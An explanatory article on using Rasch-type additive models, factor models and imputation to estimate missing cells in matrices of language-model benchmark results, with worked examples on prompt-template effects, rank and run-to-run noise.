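# Rasch-type and factor models of language-model test results, and when they justify nearest-neighbour imputation

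## What is a response matrix, and what does it mean to fill in its missing cells?

A response matrix is a table of language models' test results. Each row is a model, each column is a question from a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule), and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Educational researchers have used item response theory for decades to analyse such tables, with pupils as the rows. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies that theory to AI and opens with the example of a table of 100 models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Designers of recommender systems work with tables of users and films in which most ratings are missing, and they call estimating the missing ratings matrix completion. Language-model evaluation now borrows from both fields because running every model on every question costs too much.

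Much of the computation comes from testing the same questions with different prompt templates. A prompt template is the text and formatting wrapped around a question, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter, and changing it changes which questions a model gets right. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tried 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Within a subject, most of their 15 open-source models showed an average gap of around 10 percentage points between the best and worst templates. A subject has roughly 250 questions, so testing one model with all 100 templates takes about 25,000 runs per subject and 1.4 million for the whole exam. Polo and colleagues did all these runs to test PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from as few as 200 runs per subject, or 0.88% of the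 cells. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, give a figure of 78 GPU hours for running Mistral-7B, a small model, with 205 templates on 784 school mathematics questions.

### Three tables with one name

Researchers fill in three different tables, and a result for one need not hold for another.

PromptEval works on a table with one row per prompt template and one column per question. Every row holds results from the same model, and only the text around the question changes between rows.

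In a table of models by questions, each row is a model and the template stays fixed. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) has one with 18 frontier models and 1,106,964 cells, of which 4.29% are missing, partly because some models were no longer available. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much emptier table, in which older models have nearly complete rows but a new model has answered only a small fraction of the questions. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of a web textbook, lists dozens of these tables. One of them, for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, has 72 models and 1,055 problems and is 88.8% full, because the older models were tested on earlier, shorter problem sets.

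The third table has models as rows and whole benchmarks as columns, so each cell holds an average over many questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 2,604 cells, or 23.3% of the table. The scores come from vendors and outside testers, who used different settings, and according to the paper, changing the evaluation software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) treats MMLU as a table of this kind, with one column per subject. A cell can also hold more than one number, as in *N²-Bench*, where Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) rearranged the PromptEval data into 15 models by 57 subjects, with 100 measurements in each cell, one per template, and tried to recover the full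 distribution of measurements in a missing cell.

Averaging is one reason why findings do not transfer between tables of benchmark scores and tables of individual answers. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, a single result has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while the average over 250 questions has a standard deviation of about 3. Averaging also hides effects specific to individual questions, so a table of benchmark scores can have a very simple structure even when the underlying tables of answers do not.

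The rows also differ, in that templates for one model tend to score closer together than different models do. Zhou and colleagues measured how hard it is to find the best row by adding up, over all the other rows, one divided by the squared gap to the best. On the school mathematics questions, the sum was 107,445 for 205 templates and 20,562 for 122 combinations of models and sampling settings. The sums would be the same if every other template scored 4.4 points below the best, and every other model 7.7 points below. The order of the templates also changes between models, as Polo and colleagues found no coherent preference for particular templates across their 15 models.

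### The recorded result and the probability behind it

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Polo and colleagues therefore treat each recorded 0 or 1 as a random outcome. The probability of a 1 is the correctness probability, which is the chance that this model answers this question correctly under this template. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this randomness prediction noise and found that in comparisons between two models it typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs of a cell reduces prediction noise but takes more computation. The noise also limits how accurately a single missing result can be predicted. If the correctness probability is 0.7, the best guess is "correct", and that guess will be wrong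 30% of the time however much other data there is.

Many evaluators remove most of this randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeating greedy runs of identical text changed correctness in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, whereas rewording the question changed it in up to 16.4%. Under greedy decoding, then, most cells have a probability close to 0 or 1. When a statistical model assigns such a cell 0.7, the number mostly reflects the analyst's uncertainty, not randomness in the language model's answers. It means that about 70% of the cells that look like this one hold a right answer.

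For some multiple-choice tests, the probability of a correct answer is directly available. If the model must name an option immediately, its software may report the probability it gave to the correct letter. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong records, because many commercial services don't disclose the probabilities and a reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The two kinds of data are not interchangeable. If the correct option has probability 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, greedy decoding gives the right answer every time rather than 40% of the time. Takayama and Shimizu assume that both kinds have the same expected value and warn that this requires comparable test conditions.

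### A table of three templates and three questions

Probabilities are awkward to add because they must stay between 0 and 1. Most methods in this field that model probabilities therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73%, and 2 to 88%, while −1 corresponds to 27% and −2 to 12%.

Suppose template A adds 1 to the log-odds, template B adds 0 and template C subtracts 1. Suppose also that an easy question adds 1, a medium one adds 0 and a hard one subtracts 1. Each cell below gives the log-odds, the probability and one possible recorded result.

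| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 2 → 0.88 → 1 | 1 → 0.73 → 1 | 0 → 0.50 → 0 |
| Template B | 1 → 0.73 → 0 | 0 → 0.50 → 1 | −1 → 0.27 → 0 |
| Template C | 0 → 0.50 → 1 | −1 → 0.27 → 0 | −2 → 0.12 → 0 |

Templates B and C each have one right answer out of three, although B's expected average is 50% and C's is 30%. With so few questions, chance can hide a 20-point gap.

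If the four cells in the lower right corner were missing, the other five would be enough to restore them, provided we could see the log-odds. B is 1 below A on the easy question, so it must also be 1 below A on the medium question, which gives 0. By the same reasoning, a table of 100 templates and 250 questions would need only 349 of its 25,000 cells. In practice we see only zeros and ones, not log-odds, so real methods need many more cells or further assumptions.

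The reasoning also fails if a template's effect depends on the question. Suppose template C asks for a bare number, which happens to suit the hard question, so the last cell has log-odds of 1 instead of the −2 predicted from the two effects. The difference of 3 is an interaction, and with it no set of template and question effects can reproduce all nine cells.

A table's rank is the smallest number of basic rows from which every row can be built by scaling and adding. The original log-odds have rank 2, because each row is a mixture of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the interaction raises the rank to 3. Rank also depends on the scale. The probabilities in the original table have rank 3, though they are close to rank 2, because the conversion from log-odds is not linear. A claim that test results are "low rank" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it refers to log-odds, probabilities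 or raw results. Zhou and colleagues fit the scores directly and point out that an exact rank-1 table with m rows and n columns can be filled in from as few as m + n − 1 known cells.

A factor is a hidden number that an algorithm infers from the results. Factor models give each row and each column a short list of these numbers, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. A template with the list (2, −1) and a question with the list (1, 1) get 2 − 1 = 1, which on the log-odds scale means a 73% chance. Nobody decides in advance what the factors stand for. The number of factors can differ from the rank. Truong and Koyejo show that the table above follows a model with one factor, because their version gives each question a separate constant, and that constant supplies the second basic row.

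A covariate, by contrast, is a feature one can measure before running anything, such as whether a template contains a colon, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text to represent its meaning). An untried template has covariates but no inferred factors.

### What people want from the filled table

Some users need the probability of one cell, for instance to decide which question to run next. More often the target is a row's average, which is the accuracy of a template or a model. For template i and J questions, with $Y_{ij}$ as the recorded result, Polo and colleagues write it as

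$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}.$$

They then look at the quantiles of these averages across all the templates. The median describes typical performance. The 95% quantile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile is what a user without that skill might get. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, want to find only the best row, and consider it wasteful to establish which method ranks 84th out of 100.

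A method can predict single results well but estimate a row's average badly, or the reverse. Suppose a row has 250 questions and 225 of the results are missing. If a method overestimates every missing probability by 0.05, it will still guess most single results as well as it would without that error, but the row's average will be 4.5 points too high. If its errors are four times as large but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 1 point. Fisch and colleagues warn against simply inserting predicted values because adding questions does not shrink a systematic error.

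Averaging only a few runs per template can make accuracy appear to vary more between templates than it does. Suppose 200 runs are split evenly over 100 templates, so each gets two, and every template has a true accuracy of 60%. On average, 16 templates will score 0%, 48 will score 50% and 36 will score 100%. The estimated 5% and 95% quantiles will then be 0% and 100%, though both should be 60%. Giving every template the overall average causes the opposite error on real data, because it gets the middle about right but removes the extremes. Polo and colleagues found that 200 runs were enough to estimate the median accurately, but that extreme quantiles needed more.

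Even a perfect estimate of the spread can leave the best row unknown. Polo and colleagues score an estimated distribution by sorting the true and estimated averages separately and comparing them in order. If two templates score 60% and 70% and a method swaps them, its error on this measure is zero, but anyone who deploys the template it ranks first loses 10 points. Finding the best row also requires different data. The algorithms of Zhou and colleagues stop testing rows that look poor, so they can find the top one with 5% to 15% of the usual resources but collect little data on the bottom of the table.

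Averages can also hide differences that matter to users. Faghih and colleagues reworded MMLU questions and compared two versions of Meta's Llama model whose average success rates were within 0.1 points of each other. The older version was 10 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings of a question and 9.3 points less likely to succeed on at least one. An imputation method could get both row averages right and still miss this difference, because it depends on how each model's successes are distributed across the wordings of each question.

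Finally, a full table covers only the questions in it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *New Report* by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the questions at hand, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. Imputation helps with benchmark accuracy, but the number of questions still limits how precisely generalized accuracy can be estimated. Wang calculates that a model's score of 50% on the 164 problems of the programming benchmark HumanEval has a standard error of 4 percentage points, even with every cell filled.

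Three families of methods can fill the missing cells. Additive models treat each cell as a row effect plus a column effect on the log-odds scale, and the extended Rasch model used in PromptEval computes some of those effects from covariates. Low-rank methods look for a small number of factors that reproduce the known cells. They model either the raw scores or, as in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the probabilities underlying a table of zeros and ones. Nearest-neighbour methods, as Chin and colleagues describe them, measure the distance between rows or columns using the cells known in both, then average the values of the close ones. These families can overlap, and *Coresets Before Score Sets* fills the gaps with a model that combines additive effects, a product of hidden factors and a small neural network.

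## Can the chance of a correct answer be written as a prompt effect plus a question effect?

The simplest additive model gives each template one number and each question one number. Let $\theta_i$ be the effect of template i and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of question j. The Rasch model sets the correctness probability to

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

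where σ, the sigmoid function, turns log-odds into probabilities. Subtracting a difficulty is the same as adding an easiness, so the three-by-three table in the previous section followed this model. When the effect equals the difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the model in a 1960 book on school tests, with pupils as rows. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, writes the odds of a right answer as the pupil's ability times the easiness of the question. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. According to Truong and Koyejo, the formula itself was older, and Rasch's main contribution was the principle he called specific objectivity, which requires the comparison between two rows to be the same whichever question is used. The model satisfies this principle because the difference in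 log-odds between templates A and B is $\theta_A-\theta_B$ on every question.

Rasch also showed that the row and column totals of a complete table contain all its information about the effects. Under the model, all tables of zeros and ones with the same totals are equally probable. For example, suppose templates A and B each answer one of two questions correctly, and each question is answered correctly once. Either A got the first question right and B the second, or the reverse. These two outcomes are equally likely, even if A is a much better template and the first question is much easier, because both have a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_A+\theta_B-\beta_1-\beta_2}$. Rasch proposed using this property to check the model without estimating the effects.

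The Rasch formula does not restrict a table with only one row. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that for a single language model, the formula just rewrites each question's probability of a correct answer. Any set of probabilities fits, because each question has its own difficulty. The formula does restrict a second row, which must equal the first plus a constant on the log-odds scale.

### Replacing effects with covariates

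A table of 100 templates and 250 questions has 350 effects, and 200 runs are too few to estimate them separately. Polo and colleagues therefore let PromptEval compute the effects from covariates:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(f_\psi(x_i)-g_\gamma(z_j)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ lists the template's covariates and $z_j$ lists the question's. The coefficients ψ in f are the same for all templates, and the coefficients γ in g are the same for all questions. Both functions could be neural networks, but every version that Polo and colleagues tested is linear, so f is a weighted sum of the template's covariates. If the weight is 0.4 for a colon and −0.1 for each line break, a template with one colon and two line breaks has an effect of 0.2.

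The plain Rasch model is the special case in which each template and each question is represented by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that template or question. The second of three templates, for example, has the vector (0, 1, 0), so the weighted sum equals the second coefficient. Each template gets its own coefficient, and each question gets its own difficulty.

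The linear version goes back to the linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. Fischer computed the difficulty of a question from the mental operations needed to solve it. Baghaei and Kubinger explain in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling* that the researcher decides in advance how many times each question needs each operation, then estimates from the data how hard each operation is. Later researchers used the model to study effects unrelated to a question's content, such as those of its position in the test or its format. Kubinger calls these item administration effects in *On the revival of the Rasch model-based LLTM* (2008). The wording of a prompt template has much the same kind of effect.

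Fischer's model uses covariates to describe the questions, while PromptEval uses them to describe the templates. Polo and colleagues kept a separate difficulty for each question because embeddings of the question text brought no improvement in preliminary tests. For templates, they tried counts of features such as colons and line breaks, as well as text embeddings compressed to 25 numbers. The embeddings aren't based on a hypothesis about what causes a template's effect, so their coefficients are much harder to interpret than Fischer's.

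With 25 template coefficients and 250 difficulties, the model still has 275 unknowns. Using covariates reduces only the number of template parameters. Each coefficient can be estimated from all 200 runs, whereas a separate effect for each template would have to be estimated from two. This approach assumes that the covariates capture everything about a template that matters, so two templates with the same covariates must have the same effect, however different their results are.

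### Fitting the model, and which runs to choose

PromptEval chooses the coefficients that make the recorded results most probable. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of cells that were run. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

$$\ell=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[Y_{ij}(\theta_i-\beta_j)-\log\big(1+e^{\theta_i-\beta_j}\big)\Big],$$

with the effects computed from the covariates. For linear functions this is ordinary logistic regression. Polo and colleagues fit it to fewer than 2,000 runs in a few seconds on a laptop.

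In the plain Rasch model, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero when the fitted probabilities for the questions template i has answered add up to its number of right answers. A template with 7 right answers out of 10 gets fitted probabilities that average 0.7. A template with 10 out of 10 would need ten probabilities of exactly 1, which no finite effect can produce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, note that the likelihood has no maximum if any row or column is all right or all wrong, and they suggest limiting the size of the effects. This happens often with small budgets, as in the earlier example of 100 templates with two runs each, where about half scored 0% or 100%.

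The data also leave one number undetermined. Adding 5 to every template effect and every difficulty changes no probability, because only the differences enter the model. Chen and colleagues resolve this by requiring the row effects to add up to zero, so 100 templates and 250 questions have 349 free effects instead of 350. Choosing a different rule would not change any filled cell.

Gaps in the data can cause a more serious ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator runs templates 1–50 only on questions 1–125, and templates 51–100 only on questions 126–250. If the second group scores higher, its templates may be better or its questions easier, and the data can't show which. In general, a template and a question are linked if the evaluator has run them together. Chen and colleagues prove that the log-odds of the known cells determine those of all the others if and only if chains of these links connect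 every template and question.

The choice of runs therefore matters. If an evaluator draws 200 cells at random from the table, about 13 of the 100 templates will get no runs at all, while others get five or more. Polo and colleagues use two-way balanced sampling instead, which chooses one cell at a time:

1. Among the templates with the fewest runs so far, pick one at random.
2. Among the questions not yet run with that template, find those with the fewest runs so far and pick one at random.
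3. Run that cell, and repeat until the budget is used up.

After 200 runs each template has exactly two, but this balance does not make the table connected. With 250 questions, the second step never needs to reuse a question, so the table splits into 100 separate groups, each with one template and two questions, plus 50 questions with no runs. The likelihood then has no maximum, even when the template effects come from covariates, because each tested question has a single result and making its difficulty more extreme always improves the fit. The paper's fitting criterion is the likelihood alone, so PromptEval's estimates at this budget must depend partly on how the software keeps the coefficients finite, for example by penalising large values. With 400 runs, 150 of the questions get a second run, and these second runs usually connect most of the table.

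### From fitted probabilities to a template's accuracy

The target is the template's average over all J questions, and for some of them the result is already known. Polo and colleagues keep the known results and use predictions only for the rest. If $\mathcal{J}_i$ is the set of $n_i$ questions tested with template i, the estimate is

$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\Big[\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin\mathcal{J}_i}\hat p_{ij}\Big]=\frac{n_i}{J}\,\bar Y_i+\Big(1-\frac{n_i}{J}\Big)\bar p_i,$$

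where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability, $\bar Y_i$ the average of the known results and $\bar p_i$ the average prediction for the untested questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a template gets 7 of its 10 tested questions right. If the predictions for the other 90 average 0.55, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.565, well below the raw score of 0.70. In the plain Rasch model, the fitted probabilities for the ten tested questions average exactly 0.70, so the drop to 0.55 comes entirely from the untested questions being harder, as estimated from other templates' results.

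If the model is right and its parameters are known, this mixture of known results and predictions has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate based on the same runs. But the known results do little to limit the error if the model is wrong. For example, a template with two runs on a 250-question subject gets 99.2% of its estimate from predictions.

PromptEval computes this estimate for every template, sorts the results, and takes the median and other quantiles. The basic estimator, without covariates, comes from earlier work by the same group, who called it Performance-IRT. The version with covariates is called X-pIRT.

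### When the estimates converge to the truth

Polo and colleagues prove that for linear f and g, every quantile estimate converges to the true quantile as the numbers of templates and questions grow. The average gap between the sorted estimates and the sorted true accuracies also goes to zero. The theorem has three conditions:

- The covariates stay within a fixed bound.
- Every template has the same number of untested questions, and this number grows faster than the logarithm of the number of templates.
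- The additive model is correct, and the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones.

The proof first shows that small errors in the coefficients cause only small errors in the effects, because the covariates are bounded. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.1 in a log-odds moves a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even perfect probabilities differ from the results the untested cells would have given, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. For I templates with m untested questions each, the chance that this difference exceeds ε for at least one template is at most $2Ie^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 100 templates, this bound is 0.3% for a difference of 15 points if each has 248 untested questions, and for a difference of 2 points if each has 14,000. If every template's estimate is close to the truth, the quantiles are too.

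The theorem allows the tested fraction of the table to shrink towards zero, which suits the method's purpose. But it gives no error margin for a particular budget and does not cover tables in which templates and questions interact.

How hard the third condition is to satisfy depends on the covariates. If 25 numbers describe each template and another fixed set describes each question, the number of coefficients stays the same as the table grows. Every new run adds information about the same coefficients, and standard results on logistic regression show that the estimates converge under mild conditions. With one-hot vectors, each new template or question adds a coefficient, so more runs help only if the number of runs per template and per question also grows. The versions of PromptEval that Polo and colleagues tested still have a separate difficulty for every question, so this argument, which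 assumes a fixed number of coefficients, does not cover them.

Estimates of how much two questions differ in difficulty can be wrong even with unlimited templates. Suppose there are only two questions, their true difficulties differ by 1, and both are asked with each template. Templates with two right or two wrong answers get infinite effects and give no information about the difference. For a template with one right answer, the two fitted probabilities of a correct answer must add up to 1, which places the template's effect midway between the two difficulties. If d is the estimated difference, the fitted chance of a correct answer to the easier question is then σ(d/2). Among these templates, the true share with a correct answer to the easier question is σ(1), or 73%. Setting σ(d/2) equal to σ(1) gives d = 2, twice the true value.

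This is an instance of the Neyman–Scott problem, in which the number of unknowns grows with the data. Chen and colleagues explain that comparing only rows with the same total still gives correct estimates of the difficulties, which in this example means solving σ(d) = 73%. The method depends on Rasch's separation of row and column effects, and they note that extending it to more general factor models is not straightforward.

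Their own theorems cover the case in which both dimensions grow. If the effects stay bounded, the known cells link all the rows and columns, and the number of known cells per row and column grows fast enough, the estimates of all the effects and all the cells' log-odds converge together to their true values. The known cells need not be a random sample. For a table with more questions than templates, one requirement is that the number of runs per question grow faster than the square root of the number of templates. A single table can't meet or fail a condition about growth, but for a sense of scale, the square root of 100 templates is 10, and the largest budget that Polo and colleagues tried, 1,600 runs, gives each of 250 questions about six runs.

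Under somewhat stronger conditions, Chen and colleagues also derive the uncertainty of each estimated log-odds:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\beta_j)\approx\frac{1}{\sum_{\text{row } i}p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{\sum_{\text{column } j}p(1-p)},$$

where the sums run over the known cells in that row and column. For large tables, each of the two terms equals the theoretical minimum for estimating one effect when the effects on the other side are known. They checked the formula on simulated tables of 5,000 rows and 200 columns, half of them observed, and found that their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. PromptEval's tables are far smaller. If a template has 16 runs and a question has 6, all with probabilities near 0.5, the variance is 1/4 + 1/1.5 = 0.92. A cell estimated at 50% then has an approximate 95% interval from 13% to 87%.

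A template's average is easier to estimate, and the same formula shows how much the Rasch model can improve on simply averaging its runs. Suppose the difficulties are known, and a template has a 90% chance of a correct answer on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. With 16 runs on randomly chosen questions, the simple average has a standard error of 12.5 points, partly because the template may get more easy questions than hard ones. The Rasch estimate corrects for that and has a standard error of about 7.5 points. If the template has a 50% chance on every question, the questions are equally hard, so the two estimates are equally precise. Covariates can reduce the error further by pooling the results of similar templates. This agrees with the experiments of Polo and colleagues, in which the plain Rasch version estimated the distribution of accuracies much better than simple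 averages did, and the versions with covariates did best.

### What additivity requires

If template effects and question difficulties only add, the questions have the same order of difficulty under every template, and the templates have the same order of quality on every question. Suppose template A has an 80% chance of a correct answer on an arithmetic question and 60% on a history question, while template B, which asks for step-by-step working in a format that suits only history, has 60% and 80%. No template effects and question difficulties can produce these four numbers. Adding covariates does not fix this, however detailed they are, because f depends only on the template and g only on the question.

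In an additive model, templates must agree on both the order of the questions and the gaps between them in log-odds. A template that adds 1 to the log-odds of every question fits the model, even though it raises a 50% chance to 73% and a 95% chance only to 98%. Adding 3 percentage points to both chances would keep the questions in the same order but violate additivity, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.1 on the first question and 0.9 on the second.

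Multiple-choice questions cause a further difficulty because a guess can be right. With four options, a template scores about 25% even if the model only guesses, whereas the Rasch model allows the probability to fall to zero. Truong and Koyejo describe a model with a guessing floor c, in which the probability is c + (1 − c)σ(·). Suppose that a template adds 1 to the log-odds inside σ, raising σ from 12% to 27%. With a floor of 25%, the chance of a right answer rises from 34% to 45%, an increase of only about 0.5 in log-odds. The template's effect then seems smaller on hard questions than on easy ones, which appears as an interaction in a plain Rasch model.

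The additive model restricts probabilities, so a template can fail an easy question and pass a hard one by chance without contradicting it. Truong and Koyejo caution that these probabilities have a different interpretation when a language model's answers are deterministic. Suppose template A always gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong, and template B always does the reverse. A's results fit the additive model only if the first question is easier, and B's only if the second is. Under greedy decoding, one stable pair like this rules out additivity as a literal description of the language model, though it can still work as a summary of many cells. The additive model then predicts a template's average accurately only if the differences it leaves unexplained cancel within that template's row. They will not cancel in an algebra benchmark if the template does better than predicted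 on every algebra question.

Educational researchers disagree about what to do when the Rasch model does not fit. Truong and Koyejo report that followers of Rasch discard the questions that do not fit, because they believe those questions measure something else, while others adopt a more flexible model. Someone who wants to know the accuracy on a given benchmark cannot discard questions, because doing so changes the quantity being estimated.

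### Rank before and after the sigmoid

An additive table of log-odds has rank 2 at most. With θ and β as columns of effects and **1** as a column of ones, the table is

$$M=\theta\mathbf{1}^\top-\mathbf{1}\beta^\top,$$

so every row is a mixture of just two rows, a row of ones and the row of difficulties. The reverse does not hold. Let the first question have log-odds θ and the second 2θ − 1. A table of such questions also has rank 2, but a template with θ = 0 finds the first question easier (0 against −1), and one with θ = 2 finds the second easier (3 against 2). This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, in which questions differ in how strongly they respond to the row effect. Finding that a table of log-odds has rank 2 therefore does not show that prompts and questions act separately.

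The sigmoid usually raises the rank, as it did for the three-by-three table in the previous section. With that table's template effects and difficulties both in the order −1, 0, 1, the log-odds and the probabilities are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-2\\1&0&-1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
P=\begin{pmatrix}0.500&0.269&0.119\\0.731&0.500&0.269\\0.881&0.731&0.500\end{pmatrix}.$$

M is a 3-by-3 table of rank 2, so its determinant is zero. The determinant of P is about 0.003, so P has rank 3. But the closest table of rank 2 differs from P by only about 0.4 percentage points in a typical cell, far less than the noise in a real evaluation.

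That closeness depends on the effects being small. If all the effects and difficulties are three times as large, M still has rank 2, but the determinant of P rises to 0.08 and the error of the best rank-2 table rises to about 3.5 points. Ganti, Balzano and Willett (2015) found the same pattern in a larger example in *Matrix Completion Under Monotonic Single Index Models*. They passed each cell of a 30-by-20 table of rank 5 through a sigmoid and counted the factors needed to reproduce the result to within 1%. The number grew rapidly as they made the sigmoid steeper.

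When the effects are very large, the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Three templates of increasing quality and three questions of increasing difficulty can then give the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One scale of quality and one of difficulty explain this table completely, yet it has rank 3, and a 100-by-100 table built the same way has rank 100. A low-rank model of the recorded results can therefore need many factors where a model of the log-odds needs only one effect per template and one difficulty per question.

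Fitting the log-odds directly avoids the problem. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) notes that estimating a Rasch model is closely related to 1-bit matrix completion, in which one observes some zeros and ones and assumes that a simple table of real numbers lies behind them. A common method for that task, which alternates between updating the rows and the columns, is the same as maximising the Rasch likelihood over both sets of effects. Ganti and colleagues also estimate the shape of the curve that links the hidden table to the probabilities. They prove an error bound that depends on the rank of the hidden table, however high the rank of the probabilities is.

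## Do prompts and questions act separately?

Additivity can fail in any block of two templates and two questions, so that is the place to test it. Write $M_{ij}$ for the log-odds of a right answer with template i on question j. For templates A and B and questions 1 and 2, the double difference is

$$D=(M_{A1}-M_{A2})-(M_{B1}-M_{B2}).$$

Each bracket is the gap between the two questions under one template. In an additive table both brackets equal $\beta_2-\beta_1$, so D is zero. Conversely, if D is zero in every block, one effect per template and one difficulty per question reproduce the whole table. A table of 100 templates and 250 questions has 25,000 cells. The additive model has 349 free effects, which leaves 24,651 independent double differences.

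The test applies to log-odds, not percentages. The template in the previous section that added 1 to every log-odds gained 23 percentage points on one question and 3 on another, so the double difference is 20 points in percentages but zero in log-odds. Researchers who analyse the raw zeros and ones can therefore find an interaction in a table that is additive in log-odds.

Estimating a single double difference D takes many runs. With R runs in each of the four cells and probabilities near 50%, the standard error of D is about $4/\sqrt{R}$, so an evaluator needs 64 runs per cell for a D of 1 to be two standard errors from zero. Most studies pool many blocks instead.

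### Right averages, wrong cells

Suppose two templates and two questions have these correctness probabilities:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Template B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The log-odds are 1.39 for 0.8 and −0.41 for 0.4, so D is about 3.6, a very large interaction. An additive model cannot represent any of it. The two rows have the same total, so the fitted template effects are equal. The fitted difficulties are also equal, so the model predicts 0.6 for every cell, which matches both averages exactly but is off by 0.2 in each cell.

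A model that tends to choose the first option could produce such a table. Suppose template A lists the options in their original order and template B reverses them. The model then does better with A on questions whose right answer was originally first, and better with B on those whose right answer was originally last. If the right answers are evenly spread across positions, neither template has an overall advantage.

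When fitted to a complete table, the plain Rasch model reproduces every row total, and so every template's average, whether or not the data are additive. With missing cells, an exact match is no longer guaranteed, but the errors still tend to cancel if each template's runs are spread evenly over both kinds of question. Accurate averages are therefore weak evidence for additivity, and so is the success of PromptEval, because Polo and colleagues measured its error on the templates' averages and the quantiles of those averages.

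The difference does matter to someone who needs individual cells. Choosing the better template for each question would give 80% accuracy in this example, but the additive fit gives no basis for choosing between them. Its best guesses for single results are also correct only 60% of the time, compared with 70% for guesses based on the true probabilities.

### Interaction or run-to-run noise?

In real data the probabilities are hidden. Suppose each cell's probability is either 0.8 or 0.4, chosen independently with equal chance. With one run per cell, each result is then correct 60% of the time, just as it would be if every cell had a probability of 0.6, so adding more cells can't distinguish the two cases.

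A second run of each cell can. If every probability is 0.6, the two runs agree 52% of the time. If half the cells have 0.8 and half have 0.4, they agree 60% of the time. Statisticians generalise this comparison by splitting each result into parts:

$$Y_{ijr}=\mu+a_i+b_j+(ab)_{ij}+e_{ijr}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect of the template, $b_j$ is the effect of the question, $(ab)_{ij}$ is their interaction, and $e_{ijr}$ is the residual for run r of that template-question pair, or cell. The variances of these terms are called variance components. Differences between runs of the same cell give the variance of e, and the remaining non-additive variation comes from the interaction. With only one run per cell, $(ab)$ and e can't be separated.

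The same limit applies to larger designs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses AI agents' results by benchmark, question, model and scaffold (the software around the model), and notes that the four-way interaction mostly can't be separated from variation between runs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran each cell three times to study LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers). The repeats at first looked perfectly consistent because the provider's system had stored the first reply and returned it in 99.8% of the repeated cells. An evaluator who missed this would have mistaken all the noise for interaction.

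Run-to-run noise can be large even when the template never changes. *Beyond the Singular* reports 50 randomly sampled answers per question for four models on four benchmarks. The published standard errors imply that noise made up about 16% of the variance of single results for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 76% for Ministral 8B on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Most of this noise disappears under greedy decoding, and a cell that deviates from the additive prediction will usually deviate again on a rerun. Such a deviation is an interaction by definition, but it may be no easier to predict from other cells than noise is.

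Two rows can also be compared directly. If the difference between their correctness probabilities varies from question to question, that variation is an interaction on the percentage scale. Wang estimates this variation for pairs of models after removing the noise between runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the noise did.

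Single runs are still useful if the interaction has a pattern. Suppose a benchmark contains many questions of each kind in the table above, and half of the templates behave like A and half like B. The additive fit predicts 0.6 for every result, so each residual is the result minus 0.6. Across templates, the residuals of two questions have a correlation of about 0.17 if the questions are of the same kind and about −0.17 if they are of different kinds. With 100 templates, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so a single pair is weak evidence, but 250 questions form 31,125 pairs, and the pattern across them is clear.

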